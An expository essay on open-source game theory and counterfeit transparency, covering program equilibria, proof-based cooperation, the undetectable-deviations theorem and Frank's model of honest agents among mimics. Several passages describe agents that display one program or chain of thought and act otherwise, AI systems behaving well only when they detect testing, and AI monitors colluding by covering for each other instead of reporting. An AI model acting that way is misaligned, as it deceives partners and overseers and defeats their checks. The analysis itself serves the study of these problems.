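# Counterfeit transparency: agents that show one program or line of reasoning and run another

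## What an inspectable agent is, and how its display can be false

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are programs that can read one another's code before they act. Ordinary players have to guess what the other side will do, or rely on reputation, contracts and repeated dealings. A program that can read its opponent's code can also make its own cooperation depend on what that code does. The theory began with software, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also applies it to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it.

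The benefit depends on the code being genuine. An agent's display is the code, reasoning or other account of itself that it shows to others. Its executed program is the program that produces its actions. The display is counterfeit when the two differ in a way that matters to the other party.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells it as a story about two computer users who each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both do better if both open it than if both keep it closed, yet each does best by keeping their own closed while the other opens. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put these numbers on it, with the row player's payoff first:

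| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

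In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program takes the text of the other program as its input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). The notation run(p‖q) stands for the action that program p returns after reading program q, so submitting p and q produces the pair of actions run(p‖q), run(q‖p), and the table gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the players' choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different one. A pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, but there are now others, and some of them are cooperative.

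Several people found this independently. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, and so ought to reach the better one. To avoid the philosophical trouble in that argument, Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the rational players with programs. He took up a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads, though Binmore thought cooperation in the dilemma irrational. As Howard's paper was going to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

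Rubinstein treated the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, which includes an exercise in building two machines that recognise each other. Tennenholtz then named the equilibrium and proved that program equilibria can deliver any combination of payoffs the players can reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 0, so mutual cooperation at 2 each qualifies. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

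### CliqueBot: cooperate with an exact copy

All the early papers rely on more or less the same program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other is identical to my own text: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, CliqueBot defects, and the deviating player gets at most 0, so neither player gains by deviating.

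A program can contain a full description of itself, and Howard explains how in plain English. His algorithm has two parts, a set of instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. To recognise a copy of itself, the algorithm checks that the opponent's first part matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotes. He also gives a short BASIC program that does this. In his illustration, five copies of this strategy and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs, which give 1 rather than 0 for mutual defection, the self-recognising programs score 13 each and the defectors 9.

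An agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against a copy that differs only in an added comment, an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two designers who write the same policy with different spacing get mutual defection, so they have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### DupocBot: cooperate on proof

Critch and colleagues describe a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"; Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. The proof it searches for can be at most k characters long.

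```
DupocBot(k)(other):
    if a proof of at most k characters exists that
       other returns C against DupocBot(k): return C
    otherwise: return D
```

DupocBot checks each string up to the length limit to see whether it is a valid proof about the opponent's code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then the opponent cooperates whenever DupocBot does. No opponent can therefore exploit DupocBot, and it never receives the payoff of −1.

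Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and both would defect.

Two DupocBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that the two DupocBots cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can see that a short proof of S would make S true, because finding that proof triggers cooperation. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

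The argument runs roughly as follows. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate". If the agents have a proof of Ψ, they can verify that they have it. Together with Ψ, that fact gives them a proof of mutual cooperation, and their code makes them cooperate when they have such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This reasoning therefore proves Ψ, and the agents cooperate.

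The equilibrium holds because a player facing DupocBot could get more than 2 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, which pays 3, and soundness rules that out. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot cooperates with programs written in other languages or designed quite differently, as long as it can verify their cooperation within its budget. It defects against a program too complex for it to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated.

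Instead of proving facts about its opponent, a program can run the opponent's code and respond to what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies such programs. With a small probability ε, the simplest one cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the resulting action. The ε stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. This method suits code that nobody can prove much about, such as a large neural network.

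### The text read and the program run

Comparison, proof and simulation all take the opponent's text as input, so they lead to safe cooperation only if that text is the program the opponent will run.

In Tennenholtz's model, the set-up guarantees that the program an agent shows is the one it runs. Both agents' programs sit on one shared computer, and Tennenholtz uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The file that CliqueBot compares is the file that the machine runs. Critch and colleagues make the same assumption less conspicuously. Every agent in their code has a `source` field, which they stipulate holds "a valid copy" of the agent's code. The game gives each agent the other's `source` field and then runs the agents themselves. The field and the running agent are separate objects, and only the stipulation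 guarantees that their code matches.

Howard compared his programs to a gene that evolutionary biologists had discussed. The gene gives its bearers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them generous to anyone with the label. A mutant with the beard but not the generosity would exploit the rest. Howard thought his programs escaped this problem because their label is the gene itself, and he was right about his model. But if an agent can show one program and run another, its label is separate from its gene, and it can exploit others as the mutant does.

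Let d be the program a player displays and e the program it executes. Each executed program reads the other player's display, so the outcome is run(e₁‖d₂), run(e₂‖d₁). Suppose player 1 is an honest legible agent, one that displays the program it executes and cooperates with others that pass inspection. It displays and runs CliqueBot. Player 2 displays CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects. Player 1's program finds that the two texts are identical and cooperates, so player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. Player 2 is a mimic, an agent that uses a counterfeit display to win cooperation while it defects. It would have earned 2 by running the program it displayed, so if forging the display doesn't reduce its payoff, the cooperative pair is no longer an equilibrium.

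DupocBot does no better, which is perhaps more surprising because it was unexploitable in the earlier case. Its proof is still valid, but the proof is about d₂, and the program that acts is e₂. Duclaux and colleagues find a related failure under partial transparency, where each program receives some information about the other but not its full text. Their adapted DupocBot gets a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, and cooperates if enough of the probability falls on programs that pass its test. Every program that passes would cooperate with it, but the actual opponent may not be one of them, so the guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

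### Three ways for a display to be false

The simplest forgery is substitution, where the agent shows one program and runs another. For example, a charity might publish the code that allocates its donations, including a rule to match any partner that gives to a joint fund. Partners read the rule, verify it and contribute, but the charity's server runs an older version without the rule. The published code is sound, but even a perfect analysis of it would not help the partners, because it would not show which code the server runs. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running, is meant to address this problem.

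An agent can also show reasoning that does not produce its action. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma writes, before it moves, that it has studied the other program, expects it to cooperate and will cooperate in return. A lookup table had already determined the move, and it lists defection for any partner the agent will not meet again. The same program produced both the explanation and the move, so a hardware certificate for that program would be accurate, but the explanation played no part in the decision. This matters for language models, which often write a chain of thought, a text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how far such reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. This kind of display can be false without any plan to deceive, since a system may produce plausible reasons through a process separate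 from the one that determines its action.

An agent can also behave as shown only while someone is checking. Suppose a buyer tests a trading agent on a hundred sample deals and it cooperates in all of them, but it defects on any deal larger than the largest in the sample. The display is the test record, and each entry in it is true, but the record is false as an account of what the agent will do in a larger deal. Duclaux and colleagues use tests like these to illustrate an undetectable deviation, a change in what a program does that leaves everything the other player observes unchanged. Here, the agent can change its conduct on any input outside the test set. They argue that testing deters this only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real interaction, and they connect this to the worry that AI systems recognise when someone is evaluating them. Cooper and colleagues build that condition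 into their programs, whose simulated copies cannot tell that they are simulations. This is possible because the simulating program controls the inputs the copies receive, whereas a buyer testing an agent on sample deals usually has much less control over its inputs.

A mimic can combine these methods, and a remedy for one may not work against the others. An agent running certified code can still give misleading reasons or behave differently on inputs that no tester tried.

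### Tricks in plain sight

Some programs fool their readers even though the code they show is the code they run. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan describes entering a tournament for programs that read each other's code. Many of the programs cooperated if they found a string of text meaning "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest, from around 2014, in which entries also searched for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway.

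That program deceived its opponents, but its display was not counterfeit, because the code they read was the code that ran. The instruction to defect was in that code, and they missed it because they read badly. CliqueBot would have detected that the text differed from its own, and DupocBot would have found no proof of cooperation, so both would have defected. More careful reading defeats a trick in visible code, but it doesn't help against a substituted program, because the instruction to defect is not in the displayed text.

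The distinction is harder to apply when the code is a large neural network. Even if a developer publishes the true weights, readers may be unable to work out what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about such a program may be difficult or impossible. Readers then rely on the system's written account of its reasons and its behavior in tests. Both of these displays can be false even when the published program is genuine.

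There are three main positions on what mimics do to cooperation. The most pessimistic is that a display anyone can fake without penalty carries no information, so inspection is worthless and the players return to mutual defection. A more hopeful position is that honest legible agents can survive among mimics if forgery lowers a mimic's payoff enough or inspectors catch enough of it. The third is that the problem is one of verification, which could be addressed either by tying the display to the program that runs or by checking the agent's actions instead.

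## The view that free counterfeits make inspection worthless

A player that displays CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects earns 3 against a genuine CliqueBot, which gets −1. This works only if the opponent believes the display. An opponent who expects a counterfeit does better to defect, and then both get 0. An honest player can't escape this by showing a more convincing text, because a mimic can freely show the same text. The pessimistic view holds that whenever forging is free, a display carries no information about what its owner will do, so the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both defect.

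Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this view. It applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions, and it covers forged code as well as black-box tests and other partial views of a program.

### Transparency maps

In the model, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. This belief is a probability distribution over all the programs the other player might have submitted, and a transparency map determines which belief the program gets. τ₂(p) is the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits p, and τ₁ is the map in the other direction. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, their actions are run(p₁‖τ₁(p₂)) and run(p₂‖τ₂(p₁)).

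When τ₂(p) puts all its probability on p itself, player 2's program has exact information about player 1's program, as in the ordinary program game. If τ₂(p) is the same for every p, player 2's program gets no information about its opponent, and player 2 is in effect just choosing an action. Many real cases fall between these two. For example, if player 2 can find out only which company built player 1's program, τ₂ gives the same belief for every program from that company, and player 2 can't tell a cooperative program from a treacherous one by the same developer.

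The model can include forgery if each player submits a pair (d, e), where d is the program it displays and e is the program it runs, and the other player's belief depends only on d. The other player then cannot distinguish between pairs that display CliqueBot's text but run different programs.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that undetectable deviations are always available. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program p it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every action x, there is a program r that meets two conditions:

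1. τ₂(r) = τ₂(p), so player 2 cannot distinguish r from p.
2. run(r‖μ) = x, so r plays x when it receives μ.

Player 1 must be able to keep the same appearance, whatever it is showing, and take any action it likes. A player who can forge for free meets both conditions, because it can move from (d, e) to (d, "always play x"). The display is still d, so player 2's belief doesn't change, and the new executed program plays x on any input.

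The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means the players don't randomise.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose p₁ and p₂ form a program equilibrium in which player 1 plays a₁ and player 2 plays a₂. Let μ be the belief that player 1's program receives, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the original game. By assumption, some program r looks the same as p₁ to player 2 and plays x when it receives μ.

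If player 1 submits r instead of p₁, player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. Player 2 hasn't changed its program, so r receives μ and plays x. The outcome changes from (a₁, a₂) to (x, a₂).

Since p₁ and p₂ were in equilibrium, this switch cannot have raised player 1's payoff. But x was a best reply to a₂, so a₁ must have been just as good. The same argument applies to player 2, so each action is a best reply to the other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

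The theorem also holds in the other direction. For any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium action. Neither player can then gain by switching programs, because the other's action is fixed. Mutual defection therefore remains a program equilibrium however much of each other's code the programs can read.

Duclaux and colleagues compare their result to a principle that the economist Bengt Holmström established for employment contracts in 1979. A new measurement can improve a contract only if it carries information about what the employee did beyond what the employer already observes. Similarly, no program can reward or punish the other player for conduct that doesn't affect the program's belief.

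### One forger is enough

Each half of the proof uses only one player's ability to deviate, and Duclaux and colleagues also state the result for a single player. If player 2 has undetectable deviations, player 2's action is a best reply to player 1's in every pure program equilibrium, whether or not player 1 can forge anything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any action, so if player 2 can forge, it defects in every pure equilibrium. The one-player theorem doesn't restrict player 1's action, but player 1 can guarantee itself at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects. It would get −1 by cooperating with a defector, so it defects too, and both players get 0.

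An honest player therefore can't restore cooperation by making its own code perfectly transparent. Its partner can verify that the honest player would return cooperation, but has no reason to cooperate because it can look cooperative and still defect.

The power to forge also harms the player who has it. If neither player could forge, two CliqueBots would be in equilibrium and each would get 2. Once player 2 can forge, and player 1 knows it, player 2 gets 0 in every pure equilibrium. The mimic that got 3 at the start of this section faced a victim with wrong expectations, which no player has in equilibrium. Player 2 would therefore benefit from losing the ability to forge, provided player 1 could see that it was gone.

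This result becomes desirable when the cooperation is collusion. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that people set to check one another, where cooperating means covering for each other instead of reporting misconduct. If an overseer could prevent the systems from detecting betrayal in advance, that cooperation would lose its basis.

### When testing deters defection

The same model applies when player 2 tests a program instead of reading its code, except that player 2's belief then depends only on the test record. The trading agent that cooperated on a hundred sample deals and defected on larger ones made an undetectable deviation in this sense.

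Tests can deter defection only if the program can't tell them from the real encounter. Suppose the buyer sends the agent 100 test orders and one real one, and they all look alike. A program chooses its action from its input, so any rule that makes it defect on the real order also makes it defect on test orders of the same kind, and the buyer can see this in the record. But if the real order is for a larger sum or comes from a live payment account, the agent can use that difference to defect only on the real order, and the 100 successful tests don't protect the buyer.

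More tests help only if they are more like the real encounter than the earlier tests were. If an agent treats small and large orders differently, an inspector learns no more about how it will handle a large order from a thousand small ones than from a hundred.

### Bagwell's result on noisy commitment

Economists had an earlier reason to think that commitment depends on near-perfect observation. A player who moves first can often gain by committing to an action that it wouldn't otherwise take, because the other player sees this and adapts. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates this advantage.

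Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs of Bagwell's two-by-two example. One way to picture it is as a market with two firms. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and the follower chooses a small or a moderate one. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: small | Follower: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

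If the firms choose at the same time, the leader earns one more from moderate output than from large output, whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to moderate output is moderate output, so each firm gets 4. If the leader chooses first and the follower sees the choice, the leader does better with large output, because the follower replies with small output and the leader gets 5 instead of 4.

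Now suppose that the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. In a pure equilibrium where the leader chose large output, the follower would be certain of that choice, so it would treat a "moderate" signal as an error and produce the small amount anyway. But then the leader could earn 6 by switching to moderate output, so large output can't be part of a pure equilibrium. In the only pure equilibrium, both firms choose moderate output and get 4. The same argument holds for a signal that is right 99.99% of the time.

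This result appears to strongly support the pessimistic view only because it is restricted to pure equilibria. Under that restriction, even a tiny flaw in observation seems to have the same effect as no observation at all.

### The reply from mixed equilibria

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, with an outcome close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small. Bagwell had derived the mixed equilibria of his own example but emphasised the pure one. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that nobody had justified restricting attention to pure equilibria.

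In the equilibrium they had in mind, with a signal that is right 99% of the time, the leader chooses large output 99% of the time and moderate output 1% of the time. The follower always chooses small output when the signal reads "large", and does so about 49% of the time when it reads "moderate".

The follower now has a reason to use the signal, because the leader sometimes chooses moderate output. A signal of "moderate" can come from large output and a wrong signal, with probability 0.99 × 0.01, or from moderate output and a correct signal, with probability 0.01 × 0.99. These probabilities are equal, so the follower is indifferent between its two replies and is willing to randomise. Its randomising makes the leader indifferent too, because moderate output earns one point more for any given reply but makes the follower less likely to choose small output, and the two effects cancel. The leader's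 expected payoff is about 4.99, very near the 5 it would get under perfect observation.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives general formulas for a similar game that also fit the payoffs above. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader chooses large output with probability 1 − ε. After a signal of "moderate", the follower chooses small output with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches full commitment. Turocy's computations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

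*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, a game with small noise has an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation.

The game with noise therefore has several equilibria, and theory alone doesn't settle which one players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium near full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag, in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several models of how players learn or evolve. Only one model always led to the commitment outcome, and all the others could lead to the outcome where the leader has no advantage. In the published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, they report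 that many of these models lead only to the outcome with no advantage.

Human players did better than most of these models would suggest. Huck and Müller had 120 economics students in Berlin play a version of the game for five rounds, always against a new partner. In each round, a leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or false signal on the outside. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose to commit in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. These numbers would have fallen if players had learned to play Bagwell's pure equilibrium. Five rounds is a short time, but the trend clearly goes against the claim that slight noise destroys commitment.

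A small cost of looking may do more damage than a small error. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows, as its main result, that if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, then in many standard games the payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe it at all. A follower already certain of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to confirm it, so a leader that knows nobody is looking has no reason to keep its commitment. Here too, the value of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes.

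### Why noise is different from forgery

In Huck and Müller's experiment, a chip drawn from an urn decided what the experimenters wrote on the envelope, and the leader had no control over the draw. When a leader switched from large to moderate output, the likely signal also changed from "large" to "moderate". A forger would instead choose what to write on the envelope, and could write "large" every time, even when it chose moderate output.

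Randomising can't make commitment work when forgery is free. In Bagwell's example, a leader that can write its own signal gets one point more from moderate output than from large output, whatever the signal and however the follower replies, so it never has a reason to choose large output. The same argument applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player displays program d and runs program e, which sometimes cooperates. If the player replaces e with a program that always defects, the display is unchanged, so the other player acts as before, and the forger gains one point each time e would have cooperated. A player that can forge for free therefore defects in every equilibrium, including mixed ones.

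This goes a little further than the theorem, which covers only pure equilibria. The definition of undetectable deviations guarantees a suitable replacement program for each belief separately, but a program that faces a randomising opponent may receive several different beliefs. When forgery is free, a single replacement can defect on all of them.

Accidental misreading, by contrast, does little harm to a program game. Suppose that two players submit CliqueBot and that each program misreads the other's text 1% of the time, either mistaking a genuine copy for a different program or the reverse. In the payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each CliqueBot cooperates 99% of the time, so each player expects 0.99 × 3 − 0.99 × 1 = 1.98. A player that openly switches to a program that always defects gets cooperation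 only when the other program misreads it, so it expects 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A forger that shows CliqueBot but always defects expects 0.99 × 3 = 2.97.

| Player 1 submits, against CliqueBot | Player 1's expected payoff with 1% misreading |
|---|---|
| Genuine CliqueBot | 1.98 |
| A program that openly defects | 0.03 |
| A program that shows CliqueBot and defects | 2.97 |

Without forgery, mutual cooperation remains a pure equilibrium until the programs misread each other 40% of the time. Bagwell's argument doesn't apply here because each program's text is also read by the other. In his game, the follower can ignore the signal without anyone noticing. A player that replaced CliqueBot with a program that ignored the other's text would show a different text, and the other program would usually respond by defecting. Bagwell's argument does apply when the reader is a person or company that inspects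 code and then decides freely what to do.

Bagwell's result is therefore weak support for the pessimistic view, because it concerns small random errors, which mixed equilibria can survive. The case against inspection has to rest on forgery, where the undetectable deviations theorem applies fully.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires that, for every program and every action, there is an indistinguishable twin of the program that takes that action, and that switching to the twin carries no penalty. These conditions are strong, and cooperation can return when any part of them fails.

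Duclaux and colleagues derive a counting test from the definition. For a player to have undetectable deviations in a game with two actions, at least two programs must share each appearance, since one has to cooperate and another has to defect on the same input. There can therefore be at most half as many appearances as programs. If a library has eight programs and the opponent can tell more than four kinds apart, the player doesn't have undetectable deviations. Passing the test doesn't prove that the player has them, because programs that look alike might also act alike.

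A mimic can break a particular cooperative equilibrium with a twin of just the program used in it. Ruling out cooperation altogether requires a twin of every program that could support it, and a single exception can be enough to keep cooperation possible. Suppose agents can forge every display except one badge, which only programs that cooperate with other badge holders can carry. One such program cooperates with anyone else who has the badge and defects otherwise. Two copies of it are in equilibrium, even though every other display can be forged, because a player that gives up the badge meets defection and gets at most 0, while a player that keeps it has to cooperate and gets 2.

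The definition also requires the two beliefs to be exactly equal. If a forgery changes the other player's belief even slightly, a program could in principle react to the change, so the theorem no longer applies. But a program that cooperates whenever its belief passes a fixed threshold may not react to a small change, and a mimic can still exploit it. Duclaux and colleagues find cooperative equilibria under partial transparency, though they leave open whether more transparency always preserves the outcomes that less of it could sustain.

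Even where the theorem holds in full and inspection is worthless, cooperation may still be possible. The players are left with the equilibria of the original game, and in some games these include cooperation. Suppose two farmers can build a shared dam only if both turn up to work, and each would rather work on the dam than stay home if the other comes. Both turning up is already a Nash equilibrium, so it remains one when forgery is free. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player wants to defect even if it is sure the other will cooperate.

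The proof uses the assumption that forgery is free at the step where player 1 swaps p₁ for r and compares the payoffs. If the swap itself lowers player 1's payoff, that loss may exceed the gain from the better reply, and the equilibrium can hold.

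## The view that honest agents can survive among mimics

The pessimistic argument depends on mimics being able to copy an honest agent's display perfectly and without effort. Many copies are flawed, and an agent that looks closely can catch some of them. In a large population, the survival of honest agents then depends on whether their average payoff is as high as that of mimics. A mimic may get a payoff of 3 from one honest partner and still do badly overall if most of the others turn it away.

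The economist Robert Frank developed this view for humans. In his account, honest agents are people with a conscience, and they display it through their blushes, voices and facial expressions.

### A conscience that others can see

*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's model, begins with a story Thomas Schelling told in 1960. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, who promises not to go to the police. Both know the victim will have no reason to keep this promise once he is free. The kidnapper therefore kills him, although both would have preferred his release. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

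Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can serve the same purpose as the shared secret. People who feel bad enough about cheating will keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. But a conscience attracts partners only if they can detect it, and anyone can claim to have one. Frank therefore relied on signs that people don't fully control, such as blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but people who are known to blush when they lie have an advantage wherever others need to trust them.

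Harrington (1989) commented on the model in the same journal, in *If homo economicus could choose his own utility function*, and Frank (1989) replied under the same title. By then Frank had expanded the argument into a book, *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

### Why mimics and honest agents can coexist

A small example with the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma table shows how the argument works. Suppose that honest agents cooperate with any partner they accept and mimics always defect. An honest agent can inspect partners, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 but lets it identify other honest agents and deal only with them, so it earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If it instead skips inspection and accepts any partner, its expected payoff is 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1, where h is the honest share of the population.

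These two payoffs are equal when h is 5/6, or about 83%. Below that share, honest agents inspect, so mimics deal only with one another and get 0. Above it, mimics are so rare that inspecting lowers an honest agent's expected payoff. Honest agents then accept everyone, and a mimic's expected payoff is 3h, one more than an honest agent's.

| Honest share | Do honest agents inspect? | Honest agent's payoff | Mimic's payoff |
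|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% | Yes | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | No | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 99% | No | 1.97 | 2.97 |

If the type that earns more becomes more common, the population moves towards 83% honest, whether it starts above or below that share, and stays near it. Honest agents survive, but some mimics always remain, because looking for them leaves an honest agent no better off.

If inspection costs c, and c is less than 2, the share of mimics at this point is c/3, so a higher cost leaves room for more mimics. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, makes the same point with an imaginary case in which every defector is born with a letter D on its forehead. Inspection would then cost nothing, so defectors could deal only with one another and would die out.

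Higher stakes reduce the share of mimics in this example. If all the payoffs are ten times as large and inspection still costs 0.5, the share falls from 17% to under 2%. A larger prize makes cheating more attractive, but it also gives honest agents more reason to inspect. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a model in which, under some conditions, higher stakes lead to fewer attempts at mimicry, more effort at detection and fewer successful mimics. The example assumes that mimics get no better at mimicry as the stakes rise. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* suggests that larger gains from cheating would also increase investment in manipulation, which could make the counterfeits harder to detect.

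### When honest agents and mimics look alike

In the example, inspection is always accurate, but in Frank's 1987 model even a careful observer sometimes mistakes a mimic for an honest agent, because the two types give off overlapping signals.

鵜野 works through the model with specific numbers. Each agent gives off a signal of trustworthiness with some strength. Honest agents' signals range from 1 to 5 and cluster around 3, while mimics' signals range from 0 to 4 and cluster around 2. A signal above 4 can come only from an honest agent, and one below 1 only from a mimic. In between, the chance that an agent is honest depends on its signal and on how common honest agents are:

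| Signal strength | Chance of honesty if 30% are honest | Chance of honesty if 70% are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 44% | 81% |
| 3.5 | 63% | 90% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

Two agents can enter a joint venture that requires trust, or a more limited one in which each can see everything the other does. In the first, an agent gets 4 if it cheats an honest partner, 3 if both are honest, 2 if both cheat, and 1 if it is honest and its partner cheats. The limited venture always gives each agent 2. An honest agent that thinks its partner is honest with probability p expects 3p + (1 − p) from the venture that requires trust, which is at least 2 when p is at least one half.

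Everyone wants a partner with a strong signal, so the agents with the strongest signals pair off first, then the next strongest, and so on. A strong signal therefore helps even a mimic, because it attracts partners who are likely to be honest.

Suppose first that honest agents are very rare. They trust only partners with signals above 4, which about 14% of honest agents have. Those few get 3 from one another, and everyone else gets 2. Honest agents average about 2.14 and mimics 2, so honesty spreads.

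If mimics are very rare instead, honest agents trust anyone with a signal above 1. That includes about 86% of mimics, each of which gets 4 from an honest partner. Mimics average about 3.7 and honest agents 3, so mimicry spreads. Each type spreads when it is rare, and the population settles at a mixture of the two.

鵜野 then deducts 0.25 from an agent's payoff for inspecting. If more than 87.5% of agents are honest, nobody inspects, because trusting a random partner gives a higher payoff than finding a certainly honest one and losing 0.25. An approximate calculation in the review places the point where both types have equal payoffs somewhere between 48% and 62.5% honest. A finer integration of the same curves gives about 63%. Some mimics in this version succeed even against partners who inspect them, unlike those in the simpler example.

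Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, find a similar mixture for a different emotion. In their game, one player decides whether to trust another. Each gets 1 if the second player honours that trust, but if the second player betrays it, the first gets −1 and the second 2. A vengeful player will lower its own payoff to hurt anyone who betrays it. A strong enough desire for revenge makes betrayal unprofitable, but if others can't recognise vengeful players, milder players do better because they avoid that loss.

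Friedman and Singh assume that players perceive each other's vengefulness with some error, and find two long-run equilibria. In one, vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and gain from trust. In the other, only non-vengeful people survive, and nobody gains anything. Imperfect perception can therefore keep a population cooperative, but it doesn't guarantee that a population will become cooperative.

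### How hard the signal must be to fake

Rare honest agents can spread in Frank's model because they sometimes give a signal that no mimic can produce. If mimics produced every signal at least a tenth as often as honest agents do, and fewer than 1 in 11 agents were honest, any agent would be more likely to be a mimic than honest, whatever signal it gave. Honest agents would therefore trust nobody and earn the same 2 as mimics, which would give them no advantage. To spread, they would have to start as a larger group or meet one another more often than by chance.

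If mimics could copy the whole range of honest signals without reducing their own payoffs, nobody could use signals to tell them from honest agents. As long as honest agents made up more than half of the population, they would trust everyone, and each mimic would earn one unit more than an honest agent. The honest share would fall to a half, and after that nobody would trust anyone. In this case Frank's model gives the pessimistic result, as the undetectable deviations theorem would suggest.

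The case for survival depends on how well mimics can fake the signal. In a review of Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) reports Frank's argument that emotions must be hard to fake, because otherwise people would stop relying on them and faking them would no longer bring any benefit. Collins doubts this because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Others may expose such people often enough to keep them rare, but then reputation would explain much of what Frank attributes to emotion.

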